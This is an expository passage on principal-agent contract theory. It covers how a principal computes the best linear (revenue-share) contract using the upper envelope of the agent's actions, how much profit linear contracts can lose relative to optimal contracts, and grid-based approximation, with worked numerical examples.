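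A principal who dislikes worst-case reasoning can still rely on the gaming argument. Barron and colleagues use ordinary probabilities, and linear contracts do best in their model because the agent can actually gamble. The principal then has to judge how easily he can gamble, which is a simpler question than what the worst conceivable action might be.

Economists often assume that the principal knows all the agent's actions, restrict her to linear contracts for convenience, and then look for the best share. Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify this practice, because the share with the best guarantee generally differs from the share that is best for the known actions. In the running example, the share with the best guarantee is 0.577, and the best share for the known actions is 1/4 or 1/2. The theorem of Dütting and colleagues does justify the practice for a principal who trusts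 her figures for R_i and c_i but not the distributions behind them. Her worst-case profit from any share equals her ordinary profit from it, so the share that is best for the known actions is also the robust choice.

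## Computing the agent's response and the best share exactly

A principal who knows the cost and outcome probabilities of every action can exactly compute the best share for a linear contract with little arithmetic.

### The cost of trying one share

The principal first computes the expected rewards R_i. Each takes m multiplications, so all n take nm. In the running example, nine multiplications give expected rewards of 0, 4 and 6. She does this only once and then no longer needs the table of probabilities, because both parties' expected payoffs under a linear contract depend only on the share, the expected rewards and the costs.

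To test a share α, the principal computes αR_i − c_i for every action and picks the largest value. This takes n multiplications, n subtractions and n − 1 comparisons. If action i gives the largest value, her expected utility is (1 − α)R_i, which takes one more subtraction and multiplication. At a share of 0.4 in the running example, the agent gets 0 from action 1, 0.6 from action 2 and 0.4 from action 3. He takes action 2, and the principal keeps (1 − 0.4) × 4 = 2.4.

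A general contract takes more work to test because each new list of payments requires a new sum over outcomes for every action, or nm multiplications in all. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 outcomes, testing 100 general contracts takes 100 million multiplications. Testing 100 shares takes about 1.1 million, and a million of those go into computing the averages R_i. A principal who already knows these averages, perhaps from summary figures, needs only the other 100,000.

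*Combinatorial Contracts* (2021) concludes that finding the best share for a large table is the same problem as finding the best contract for a project with two outcomes, so results about one apply to the other. The two-point distributions from the previous section turn any table into a project that either succeeds or fails. The expected rewards stay the same, and since only these averages matter, every share has the same effect as before. The best contract of any kind for the new project is linear, because the principal has no reason to pay for failure.

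### The upper envelope

On a graph with the share α on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the agent's expected utility on the vertical axis, each action i is a straight line of height αR_i − c_i. The line starts at −c_i when α = 0, rises with slope R_i, and reaches the action's welfare, R_i − c_i, when α = 1. A demanding, productive action has a line that starts lower and rises more steeply than the line for an easy, unproductive one.

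At each share, the agent takes the action whose line is highest. The upper envelope follows the highest line from left to right, switching whenever another line overtakes it. Dütting and colleagues introduced this picture in their 2018 paper and proved that the actions on the envelope are exactly those a linear contract can induce.

In the running example, the lines for actions 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 4α − 1 and 6α − 2. Action 1 is on top until α reaches 1/4, action 2 from 1/4 to 1/2, and action 3 from 1/2 to 1. The shares 1/4 and 1/2 are the critical values, which Feldman's survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) also calls breakpoints. A line can overtake another only if it is steeper, so an overtaken line never returns to the top, and each action on the envelope covers a single interval of shares.

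Suppose the agent switches from action k to action i. At the critical value the two lines have the same height, so αR_i − c_i = αR_k − c_k, and

α = (c_i − c_k)/(R_i − R_k).

The agent is willing to switch from action 2 to action 3 once his share reaches the extra cost divided by the extra expected reward. Action 3 costs him 1 more and raises the expected reward by 2, so he needs a share of one half.

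The formula gives a critical value only if k and i are neighbours on the envelope. Dütting and colleagues illustrate this with three actions whose expected rewards are 1, 3 and 6 and whose costs are 0, 1 and 2. For actions 2 and 3 the formula gives 1/3. A principal who offered that share to induce action 3 would expect to keep two thirds of 6, or 4. But at a share of 1/3, the agent gets nothing from action 3 and 1/3 from action 1, so he takes action 1 and she earns 0.67. Action 2 is never on the envelope, because action 3 overtakes action 1 at a lower share than action 2 does. The only critical value is 2/5, where the lines of actions 1 and 3 cross, and the principal earns 3.6 at that share.

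### A larger share never lowers the expected reward

A principal might worry that a more generous share could lead the agent to a less productive action. Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur (2023), in *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes*, rule this out with two inequalities. Let α be smaller than β, let action i be a best response to α, and let action k be a best response to β. Then

αR_i − c_i ≥ αR_k − c_k,

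βR_k − c_k ≥ βR_i − c_i.

Add the two lines. The costs cancel, and what remains rearranges to

(β − α)(R_k − R_i) ≥ 0.

Since β − α is positive, R_k is at least as large as R_i. The argument requires only that each action be a best response, so it holds for any tie-breaking rule and any number of actions.

The first inequality also gives c_k − c_i ≥ α(R_k − R_i) ≥ 0, so the agent works at least as hard at the larger share. The second gives c_k − c_i ≤ β(R_k − R_i). Because β is at most 1, the extra cost is never greater than the extra expected reward, so welfare does not fall. At a share of 1, the agent keeps the whole reward and picks an action with the highest welfare. An action with a higher expected reward but lower welfare than this one never appears on the envelope. In the six-reward instance from the first section, action 4 has the highest expected reward, 5.09, but the agent would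 need a share of 2 to prefer it to action 3.

### Where the best share can lie

The agent's action does not change between two consecutive critical values. If the agent takes action i, the principal earns (1 − α)R_i, which falls as α rises because she pays more for the same work. Her best share within the interval is therefore its left end. The left ends are 0 and the critical values, so one of these is an optimal share. With n actions there are at most n − 1 critical values, so there are at most n candidates.

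In the running example, her profit looks like this.

| Share α | Agent's action | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to just below 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| From 1/4 to just below 1/2 | 2 | Falls from 3 towards 2 |
| From 1/2 to 1 | 3 | Falls from 3 to 0 |

The principal earns 3 at both critical values, from (1 − 1/4) × 4 and (1 − 1/2) × 6, so both are optimal. Her profit jumps by 3 at a share of 1/4 and by 1 at a share of 1/2. Welfare rises by the same amounts, from 0 to 3 and from 3 to 4. The agent is indifferent when he switches, so he gains nothing and the whole increase in welfare goes to the principal.

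As Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur point out, the principal's profit may be neither continuous nor monotone in the share. Searching by trial and error is therefore risky. If she starts at 1/4 and raises the share a little at a time, her profit will fall steadily, and she may well give up before she reaches 1/2. In this example she would lose nothing by stopping, but if action 3 brought in slightly more, she would miss the best share. She can avoid this by checking her profit at the critical values.

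### The algorithm

The procedure builds the envelope from left to right. It keeps a list of actions, each with a starting share, which is the lowest share at which that action is the agent's best response.

1. Compute R_i for every action.
2. Sort the actions from the lowest R_i to the highest. If several have the same R_i, keep only the cheapest.
3. Put the least productive action on the list with a starting share of 0. Then take the others in order. For each new action i, compute the share at which its line crosses the line of k, the last action on the list.
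   - If the crossing is at or before k's starting share, delete k and compare i with the action that is now last. If none is left, add i with a starting share of 0.
   - If the crossing is at 1 or beyond, discard i.
   - Otherwise, add i to the list, with the crossing as its starting share.
4. For each action on the list, multiply R_i by 1 minus the starting share. Choose the share that gives the largest product.

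Deleting k is safe because its line is never strictly above all the others. Below k's starting share, an earlier action is at least as good for the agent, and above it, action i is. If k's line touches the envelope at a single point, the agent is indifferent there between k and a more productive action, and under the usual tie-breaking rule he takes the more productive one. Discarding i is safe because its line stays below k's for every share under 1, and at a share of 1 the principal earns nothing whichever action the agent takes.

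Most of these rules apply to the six-reward instance. Its expected rewards are 2.0125, 3.5, 4.9875 and 5.0875, and its costs are 0, 1, 2 and 2.2.

- Action 1 goes on the list with a starting share of 0.
- Action 2 costs 1 more and brings in 1.4875 more. The lines cross at 1/1.4875, or about 0.672, so action 2 goes on the list.
- Action 3 again costs 1 more and brings in 1.4875 more. It crosses action 2 exactly where action 2 starts, so action 2 comes off the list. It crosses action 1 at the same share, and goes on the list with a starting share of 0.672.
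- Action 4 costs 0.2 more than action 3 and brings in 0.1 more. The crossing is at 2, so the procedure discards it.

Two candidates remain, 0 and 0.672, and the principal does better by paying nothing, as the first section noted. Checking only the critical values would have missed this. Zero has to be a candidate whenever the agent's free action earns the principal something.

The next table counts the operations. The last column is for 1,000 actions and 1,000 outcomes.

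| Step | Operations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the R_i | nm multiplications | 1,000,000 |
| Sort | About n log₂ n comparisons | About 10,000 |
| Build the envelope | Fewer than 2n crossings | Fewer than 2,000 |
| Evaluate the candidates | At most n multiplications | At most 1,000 |

Building the envelope takes little computation because, with each crossing it computes, the procedure either deletes an action permanently or determines whether the new one joins the list. Each of these happens at most once per action. The total running time is O(nm + n log n), meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed multiple of nm + n log n. The nm term is usually larger, and anyone who starts from the full table needs about that much time just to read it.

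The principal can also use the finished list to find the agent's response to any given share. The response is the last action on the list whose starting share is no higher than the given share. Binary search finds it in about ten comparisons for a list of 1,000 actions.

All this assumes that the principal can list the agent's actions. For agents with too many actions to list, Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur describe a way to find the critical values using only best-response queries. If a nearly optimal share is enough, the principal can skip computing the envelope and try evenly spaced shares instead.

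### Comparison with the linear programs

Finding the best contract of any kind requires solving one linear program per action, as the first section explained. Each program has m unknown payments and n − 1 constraints that compare the chosen action with the others. One program therefore has about nm coefficients, and all n programs together have about n²m. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 outcomes, that is a billion coefficients before any solving begins. Finding the best share takes only a little over a million operations in total.

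With a linear contract, the program for action i has a single unknown, α. The constraint that the agent prefer i to k becomes

α(R_i − R_k) ≥ c_i − c_k.

Comparing action i with a less productive action k gives a lower limit on the share that induces i, and comparing it with a more productive one gives an upper limit. The smallest share that induces i is the highest of the lower limits (or 0, if that is higher), as long as it does not exceed any upper limit. This method takes only division and comparison, and for a small table it may be simpler than building the envelope. Doing it for all n actions takes about n² divisions.

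The two methods also used to differ in whether they were known to be strongly polynomial. Dütting and colleagues explain in their 2024 survey that an algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the table, however many digits the entries have. The envelope algorithm has this property, but nobody knew a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs until recently. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier guarantees, going back to Khachiyan's analysis of the ellipsoid method, allowed the number of operations to grow with the number of digits.

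*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) still lists the existence of a strongly polynomial algorithm for the optimal contract among the open problems from the 2024 survey. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. Finding the optimal contract requires only solving n linear programs and comparing their results, so the new algorithm also gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for the optimal contract.

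The result removes a difference in kind between the two methods, but the n programs are still larger, with n²m coefficients in total. For a small table, both methods are fast, so computing time is a poor reason to choose a linear contract.

### When the agent breaks ties the wrong way

At every critical value, the agent is indifferent between actions. The algorithm therefore returns either a share of zero or a share at which the principal relies on him to break the tie in her favor. In the running example, actions 2 and 3 both give him 1 at a share of 1/2, but the principal earns 3 if he takes action 3 and only 2 if he takes action 2. At a share of 1/4 she risks more, because he is indifferent between action 2, which earns her 3, and doing nothing, which earns her 0.

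The principal can protect herself by offering a slightly larger share. At a share of 0.51, the agent gets 1.06 from action 3 and 1.04 from action 2, so he strictly prefers action 3 and she earns 0.49 × 6 = 2.94. A share of 0.501 earns her 2.994.

If the agent always breaks ties against the principal, no share is optimal. Her profit approaches 3 as the share falls towards 1/2 or 1/4, but drops to 2 at 1/2 and to 0 at 1/4. She can therefore improve on any share above one of these critical values by moving a little closer to it. When ties are broken in her favour, the interval of shares that induces action 3 includes its left end, where her profit is highest. Unfavourable ties remove that end point, so her profit has no maximum.

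This matters little in practice. Raising the share by δ above the critical value costs the principal δR_i, as long as the share doesn't pass the next critical value. To lose at most 0.01 on action 3, she can add 0.01/6, or about 0.0017, to the share. In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues mention another common approach, in which a contract consists of the payments and a recommended action. The recommendation must be one of the agent's best responses, so he loses nothing by following it. Here, the principal would offer half of the reward and recommend action 3.

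The agent faces no tie at the best share if that share is zero and the agent has only one free action. In the six-reward instance, the principal pays nothing and the agent strictly prefers action 1, so an exact optimum exists under any tie-breaking rule.

A critical value should always be rounded up, because rounding it down can do the same damage as an unhelpful agent. The critical value in that instance is 80/119, or about 0.67227. Suppose the principal wants action 3 for some other reason. If she rounds the share down to 0.672, the agent stays at action 1 and she earns 0.66. If she rounds it up to 0.673, he takes action 3 and she earns 1.63.

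A larger safety margin may be wise if the agent is careless. Suppose that in the running example he behaves as in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* and may choose any action whose payoff to him is within 0.1 of his best, including the one that is worst for the principal. To be sure of action 3, the principal needs 6α − 2 to exceed 4α − 1 by more than 0.1, so the share must be above 0.55, and she earns just under 2.7. To be sure of action 2, she needs 4α − 1 to exceed 0.1, so the share only has to be above 0.275, and she can earn just under 2.9.

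Action 3 needs the larger margin because it brings in only 2 more than action 2, so a small increase in the share barely changes the difference between the agent's payoffs from the two. The two critical values are equally good for the principal if the agent responds exactly, but the lower one is safer if the agent is careless. The higher one has the better guarantee in Carroll's model, so it is safer against actions that the principal doesn't know about. Which value she should add a margin to depends on which risk worries her more.

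## How much profit a linear contract can give up

A principal who knows every cost and probability, and trusts the figures, has less need of the robustness arguments and will want to know how much profit she gives up by using a linear contract. In their 2018 paper, Dütting and colleagues measure this loss by dividing the profit from the best contract of any kind by the profit from the best linear one. A ratio of 1 means that she loses nothing. The ratio is 3.5/3, or about 1.17, in the running example and 2.95/2.01, or about 1.47, in the six-reward instance.

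### Projects that either succeed or fail

A linear contract costs the principal nothing if the project has only two outcomes and failure is worth zero to her. Suppose success is worth r, and action i succeeds with probability p_i. A contract then consists of a payment t_0 for failure and a payment t_1 for success, and the agent expects

t_0 + p_i(t_1 − t_0) − c_i

from action i. If t_1 is at least t_0, the principal can lower both payments by t_0. Every action becomes worse for the agent by the same amount, so he chooses the same one as before, and she saves t_0. She now pays nothing for failure and t_1 − t_0 for success, which is a linear contract with a share of (t_1 − t_0)/r. If that share is above 1, she loses money on every success and would do better to offer nothing. If t_1 is below t_0, she is rewarding failure, and offering nothing is again at least as good.

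The proof doesn't hold if the principal earns something even from failure. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which the agent can produce a reward of 1 for free or a reward of 3 at a cost of 4/3. The best contract pays the agent 4/3 for producing 3 and nothing for producing 1, which leaves the principal 5/3. Under a linear contract that pays a share α of the reward, the agent produces 3 only if 3α − 4/3 ≥ α, so the principal has to offer a share of at least 2/3. At 2/3, she pays 2 and keeps 1. She also gets 1 if she offers nothing, so the best contract earns her 5/3 times as much as the best linear contract.

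The principal overpays because the share also applies to the reward of 1 that she would have received anyway. She can avoid this by paying two thirds of the part of the reward above 1, which is 0 for the lower reward and 4/3 for the higher one. Similarly, a company whose product always reaches a certain level of sales can pay commission only on sales above that level.

The same adjustment helps in the six-reward instance, where the lowest reward is also 1. Paying the agent about 67 percent of the reward above 1 induces action 3 and leaves the principal 2.31, compared with 2.01 from the best linear contract.

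### A bound from the number of actions

With more than two outcomes, the loss can be much larger. Dütting and colleagues looked for features of the problem that limit this loss and found the following worst-case ratios.

- With n actions, the ratio is never above n, and some instances come as close to n as one likes.
- If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest, the worst ratio is of order log H, meaning that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of H.
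- If the highest cost is C times the lowest, the worst ratio is of order log C.
- The number of outcomes gives no limit once there are three of them.

The proof of the first bound uses the upper envelope, which shows the agent's best action at each share. Number the actions on the envelope from 1 to N, from left to right, and let α_i be the share at which action i begins, with α_1 = 0. At α_i, the agent is indifferent between actions i − 1 and i, so the principal receives the whole welfare increase, W_i − W_{i−1}, when he switches. She had at least zero before the switch and has (1 − α_i)R_i after it. Therefore

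W_i − W_{i−1} ≤ (1 − α_i)R_i.

The first action on the envelope is free, so its welfare is R_1, which is also what the principal earns from a share of zero. Adding up the increases gives

W_N ≤ R_1 + (1 − α_2)R_2 + … + (1 − α_N)R_N.

Each of the N terms on the right is the profit from some share, so each is at most the best linear profit, and W_N is at most N times that profit. At a share of 1 the agent chooses the action with the highest welfare, which is action N, so no contract can earn the principal more than W_N. The ratio is therefore at most N, which is at most n.

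In the running example, the welfare increases are 0, 3 and 1, and the corresponding profits are 0, 3 and 3. The bound is 3, far above the true ratio of 1.17. In the six-reward instance, only two of the four actions are on the envelope, so the bound is 2.

The principal can get a sharper figure by dividing the highest welfare by her best linear profit. This gives 4/3 in the running example and 1.48 in the six-reward instance. The calculation needs only the costs and expected rewards, so she can do it even if she doesn't know the probabilities she would need to find the best contract.

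### An instance in which every share earns the same

The ratio is close to n if each welfare increase along the envelope nearly equals the profit that bounds it. In the following instance, each action always leads to its own outcome.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Welfare | Share at which the action begins | Principal's profit at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
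| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

The agent moves from action 1 to action 2 at a share of 8.1/9 = 0.9, and from action 2 to action 3 at a share of 89.1/90 = 0.99. The principal keeps all of 1 at a share of 0, a tenth of 10 at 0.9 and a hundredth of 100 at 0.99, so no linear contract earns her more than 1. But she can instead pay 97.2 for a reward of 100 and nothing for the other rewards. The agent then breaks even on actions 1 and 3 and loses 8.1 on action 2. If ties are broken in her favour, he takes action 3 and she earns the full welfare of 2.8.

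A linear contract is expensive here because it also pays for the smaller rewards. At a share of 0.99, the agent could take action 2, collect 9.9 and keep 1.8 after costs. He will not choose action 3 unless it leaves him at least as much, so the principal has to pay 99 for work that costs him 97.2. The single bonus pays him nothing for action 2, so she only has to cover his cost of action 3.

Dütting and colleagues call this an equal-revenue setting in their 2026 introduction. In the general version, with n actions and a small number ε (0.1 in this example), action i has an expected reward of 1/ε^(i−1) and a welfare of i − ε(i − 1). The principal earns 1 at every critical share and n − ε(n − 1) under the best contract. With three actions and ε = 0.01, the expected rewards are 1, 100 and 10,000, and the best contract earns the principal 2.98 times as much as any critical share.

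The best contract in this instance pays a single bonus for the highest outcome, so it is hardly more complicated than a linear one. The 2018 paper proves that such a contract is optimal if higher rewards are stronger evidence of costlier actions and costlier actions have higher welfare. Both conditions hold here and in the running example. The six-reward instance violates the second condition because its costliest action has lower welfare than the one before it, and the best contract there is the strange one with three different payments.

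*Active systems theory*, a school of management science that developed in parallel with Western mechanism design, is less favourable to linear contracts for a similar reason. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports the school's finding that proportional pay does not outperform schemes that compensate the agent's cost or pay a fixed sum for reaching a target. Suppose producing y costs the agent y²/2. A proportional rate induces him to produce y only if it equals the cost of the last unit, which is y. The principal then pays y², twice the agent's cost.

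The single bonus is easy to exploit, however. Suppose the agent can exchange a reward of 10 for a one-in-ten chance of 100. Action 2 then pays him 9.72 on average and leaves him 1.62 after costs, so he prefers it to action 3. The principal earns 10 − 9.72 = 0.28, less than the 1 she could earn with a linear contract. The ratio of 2.8 measures her loss only if the agent cannot make gambles like this.

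### Three outcomes are enough

Another odd feature of the equal-revenue instance is that the outcome reveals the action. A principal who sees a reward of 100, for example, knows exactly what the agent did, so the action is not really hidden. Dütting and colleagues show that the loss can be large even when the outcome does not reveal the action.

They first replace the three outcomes with two, worth 0 and 100, and let the actions succeed with probabilities 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Costs and expected rewards stay the same, so every share yields the same profit as before. The best contract of any kind now earns only 1, the same as the best linear contract, because the project has two outcomes and failure is worth nothing. The ratio between the two profits therefore falls from 2.8 to 1.

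They then add a third outcome worth slightly more than success, which only the costliest action can produce. Suppose it is worth 101 and action 3 produces it one time in a hundred, with a reward of 100 otherwise. The principal can pay 9,720 for a reward of 101 and nothing otherwise. The average payment under action 3 is then 97.2, so the agent breaks even and the principal earns 2.81. The extra outcome hardly affects linear contracts, the best of which earns her 1.01, so the ratio is back to nearly 2.8.

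The same construction works for any number of actions, always with three outcomes, so the ratio can be made as large as one likes by adding actions. But few principals would sign the contract used for comparison, because it pays 9,720 for a result worth 101 and its average cost depends heavily on the one-percent probability. If action 3 produced the third outcome two percent of the time instead, the principal would pay 194.4 on average and lose about 94.

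### When the loss can be large

The bound from the reward range is often much lower than the bound from the number of actions, so an agent with a thousand actions does not necessarily expose the principal to a ratio near 1,000. To derive the reward-range bound, Dütting and colleagues group the actions on the envelope by expected reward, from 1 up to 2, from 2 up to 4, from 4 up to 8 and so on. They then repeat the sum of welfare increases, using only the most productive action in each group.

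Each increase is at most 1 − α times the expected reward of that action, where α is the share at which its line crosses the line of the group before. This α is at least the share at which the agent starts choosing the group's least productive action. Expected rewards within a group differ by less than a factor of two, so each increase is less than twice the profit from inducing that least productive action. With K groups, the ratio is at most 2K.

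If a thousand actions have expected rewards between 1 and 100, they fall into at most seven groups, so the ratio is at most 14. If the highest expected reward is less than twice the lowest, the ratio is at most 2. An action with an expected reward of zero, such as doing nothing in the running example, adds nothing to the sum and can be left out. The other two actions in that example have expected rewards of 4 and 6, so they can share a group.

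These bounds are not exact, but the logarithm is unavoidable. For example, an equal-revenue instance with ε = 1/2 and seven actions has expected rewards that double from 1 to 64. The highest welfare is 4, but the principal earns 1 at every critical share.

The argument for costs is similar. Apart from the free action, each group contains actions whose costs are within a factor of two of each other. In each group, either the expected rewards are within a factor of four of each other, or the principal can get at least half of the group's highest expected reward with a share of at most one half. Either way, the group adds at most four times the best linear profit to the sum.

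A large ratio therefore requires many actions, a wide range of expected rewards and a wide range of costs. Dütting and colleagues remark that few of the most popular versions of the model have all three features, so extreme losses seem unlikely, but ordinary losses can still be substantial. A guarantee of one fourteenth of the best profit would persuade few principals to give up a better contract, and even a ratio of 1.5 means losing a third of the best profit.

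Another simple check uses the share α that induces the action with the highest welfare. At that share, the principal keeps (1 − α) times the action's expected reward, which is at least (1 − α) times its welfare. The ratio is therefore at most 1/(1 − α). If half of the reward induces the most valuable action, she loses at most half of her profit by using a linear contract. In the equal-revenue instance she would need to offer 99 percent, so the bound is 100, which rules out very little.

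Large ratios also tend to arise when the profit at stake is small compared with the rewards. *Bayesian Agency* (2021) scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and proves that, for any ρ of at least 1, the best linear contract earns at least 1/ρ of the best profit, minus an amount that shrinks exponentially as ρ grows. It also shows that this guarantee cannot be improved much, even for a single agent whom the principal knows fully. For ρ = 2, it constructs a case in which the best contract earns more than 1/128 and the best linear one earns at most 1/512. The ratio is above 4, but the best profit is small compared with the top reward of 1.

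The guarantee in *Bayesian Agency* also holds if the principal does not know which of several possible agents she has hired. The bounds from the number of actions and from the ranges of rewards and costs assume that she knows the agent's costs. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) finds that linear contracts are close to optimal if she is sufficiently uncertain about those costs.

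### Requiring that better results never earn less

A contract is monotone if pay never falls as the reward rises. Linear contracts, debt contracts and single bonuses for the top outcome are all monotone. Dütting and colleagues prove that, with n actions, the best contract can earn almost n − 1 times as much as the best monotone one, so allowing any monotone contract does not always avoid most of the loss from using a linear one. It does in the equal-revenue instance, where the best contract is a bonus for the top outcome.

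The construction adds a wasteful fourth action to the three-outcome instance. With the numbers used here, it looks like this.

| | 0 | 100 | 100.01 | 100.02 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 97.2 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The best contract pays 9,720 for a reward of 100.01 and nothing for any other, including 100.02. The agent takes action 3 and the principal earns 2.8. A monotone contract that paid 9,720 for 100.01 would have to pay at least as much for 100.02, and the agent would take action 4 to collect that sum every time. To prevent this, the principal has to pay nearly the same for all three high rewards. She can then make almost no use of the small differences between them, and the best monotone contract earns her about 1.

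The ratio is 2.8 with four actions, and it approaches 3 as the gaps between expected rewards widen. The principal therefore has little reason to prefer the larger class of monotone contracts for its worst-case guarantee. A monotone contract may still earn her more in her own case, as in the running example, where one earns her 3.5 and the best linear contract earns her 3.

### An agent who accepts a small loss

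The bounds so far assume that the agent will switch to any action that leaves him even slightly better off. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) relax this assumption in *The Complexity of Contracts*. The principal recommends an action along with the payments, and the agent follows her recommendation if it leaves him at most δ worse off than his best alternative. They scale the problem so that no expected reward is above 1, which makes δ a fraction of the largest possible expected reward.

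They suggest that an agent might behave this way because working out the best action may be complicated and going against a proposal may be unpleasant. They also point to evidence that employees give their employers some effort as a gift. Such an agent is the opposite of the careless one in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, whose small departures from his best action hurt the principal. The relaxed model is therefore reasonable for a cooperative employee but a poor choice for a contractor who looks for loopholes.

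In the equal-revenue instance, the principal can earn much more if the agent is willing to forgo a small gain. At a share of 0.972, the agent breaks even on action 3 and would get 1.62 from action 2. If he is willing to give up that 1.62, which is less than 2 percent of the top reward, the principal can recommend action 3 and earn the full welfare of 2.8 with a linear contract.

Dütting and colleagues prove that, for any fixed δ above zero, some linear contract earns a constant fraction of the highest welfare, however many actions there are. For any γ between 0 and 1, the fraction is at least

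(1 − γ)/(K + 1),

where K is log(1/γ)/log(1 + δ), rounded up to a whole number.

The proof divides the possible shares into K + 1 intervals. The first runs from 0 to γ, and each later one ends at 1 + δ times its starting point, except that the last stops at 1. From each interval, the proof selects the most productive action that begins there. The lines of two successive selected actions cross at some share, and the principal offers that share and recommends the more productive of the two.

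The agent may prefer another action at that share, but raising the share by a factor of at most 1 + δ would make the recommended action his best response. His expected pay is at most 1, so the raise would be worth at most δ to him, and he therefore gives up at most δ by following the recommendation. The sum of welfare increases now has only K + 1 terms, and each is a profit the principal can earn, apart from a factor of 1 − γ for the first interval.

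The guaranteed fraction is small. For δ = 0.1, the best γ is about 0.68, which gives K = 4 and a guarantee of about 6 percent of the highest welfare. If the agent has 15 actions or fewer, the ordinary bound of n guarantees more, without requiring any tolerance from him. The result is most useful when the agent has very many actions, because the ordinary bound then guarantees almost nothing.

The principal may also worry that following her recommendation leaves the agent worse off than refusing the contract. She can prevent this by adding δ to every payment, which lowers her profit by at most δ.

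Dütting and colleagues also show how to convert any contract that relies on the agent's tolerance into one that does not. The new contract keeps at least a fraction 1 − √δ of the principal's profit, minus a further (√δ − δ). In the equal-revenue instance, a tolerance of 1.62 out of 100 means δ = 0.0162, so the conversion guarantees her 87 percent of 2.8, minus about 11, which is negative. The constant fraction is therefore consistent with the bound of n, because the guarantee allows the conversion to cost her more than the whole profit.

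## Approximating the best share on a grid

To compute her best linear profit exactly, the principal needs a list of the agent's actions with their costs and expected rewards, and sometimes there is no usable list. An agent who can take on any subset of 30 tasks has about a billion possible actions, and *Combinatorial Contracts* constructs cases in which the number of critical values is only one less than the number of subsets. If the agent can vary his hours continuously, his response may change at every share in an interval, so there is no finite set of critical values to check. Or the principal may have only a simulator that takes a share as input and returns the expected reward, such as a model of a salesperson fitted to past data.

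In all these cases she can pick a finite list of shares, find the agent's response to each, and offer the share that earns her the most. Each best-response query only has to return R(α), the expected reward the agent produces at share α. Her profit is (1 − α)R(α), so she doesn't need to know which action he took or what it cost him. If the simulator is random, she also has to average enough runs to keep the sampling error small.

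### Evenly spaced shares

*The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) calls a share ε-discrete if it is a multiple of ε or equal to 1. With ε = 0.2, these shares are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In general there are at most ⌈1/ε⌉ + 1 of them, however many actions there are (the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number). If no reward is above 1, the best of these shares earns the principal at most ε less than the best possible share.

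The proof rounds the best share up. Let α* be the best share and let β be the lowest grid share that is not below it, so that β is less than α* + ε. A larger share never lowers the expected reward, so

(1 − β)R(β) ≥ (1 − β)R(α*) ≥ (1 − α* − ε)R(α*).

The last expression is the best profit minus εR(α*). Since R(α*) is at most 1, the loss is at most ε.

A step of 0.2 gives these results in the running example.

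| Share | Agent's action | Expected reward | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The best shares, 1/4 and 1/2, each earn 3, so the grid loses 0.6. Rewards in this example go up to 7, so the bound on the loss is εR(α*) rather than ε. For α* = 1/4, the bound is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

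To limit her loss to a given amount, the principal can divide that amount by an upper bound on R(α*) and use the result as her step. The highest possible reward is one such bound, but querying a share of 1 gives a better one, because R(α*) cannot exceed R(1). In the running example R(1) is 6, so to lose at most 0.1 she needs a step of 1/60, or 61 queries.

Rounding down doesn't work, because the share may drop below a critical value. If the principal rounds 1/4 down to 0.2, the agent does nothing and her profit falls from 3 to 0. A finer grid doesn't fix this, because a share of 0.249 also earns her nothing.

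Rounding up also protects the principal when the agent breaks ties against her. With a step of 0.25, both critical values in the running example are on the grid. If the agent breaks ties against her, the best grid share is 1/2, which earns her 2. Shares just above a critical value earn her almost 3, so she loses 1 by staying on the grid, which is the most the guarantee allows (0.25 × 4). The guarantee still holds because the proof can use the next grid share strictly above α*, where every best response brings in at least R(α*).

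The same grid works if the principal must offer one share to a mixture of agents. The inequalities hold for each type of agent at the same α* and β, so they also hold for the average. Suppose half of the agents match the running example and the other half have twice the costs. The second type does nothing below a share of 1/2 and takes action 2 at 1/2 or above. The best single share is 1/2, which earns the principal an average of 2.5 per agent. On the grid with a step of 0.2, the best share is 0.6, which earns her 2. Her loss of 0.5 is within the bound of 0.2 × 5 = 1.

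Queries at grid shares also give an upper bound on the profit from the shares in between. Between two neighbouring grid shares α and β, the principal keeps at most a fraction 1 − α of the reward, which is at most R(β), so her profit is at most (1 − α)R(β). In the table above, this bound is 3.2 between 0.2 and 0.4, and 3.6 between 0.4 and 0.6. In every other gap it is no higher than the profit of 2.4 she has already found, so she needs to search only those two gaps. Trying their midpoints gives her a profit of 2.8 at 0.3 and 3 at 0.5. After eight queries, she has a share that earns 3 and knows that no share can earn more than 3.6.

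### Using a grid with a full table

If the principal has a table of probabilities, she should compute the expected rewards R_i once and reuse them for every share. The search then takes O(nm + n/ε) time, compared with O(nm/ε) if she recomputes them for each share. With 1,000 actions, 1,000 outcomes and a step of 0.001, that is about two million multiplications instead of a billion.

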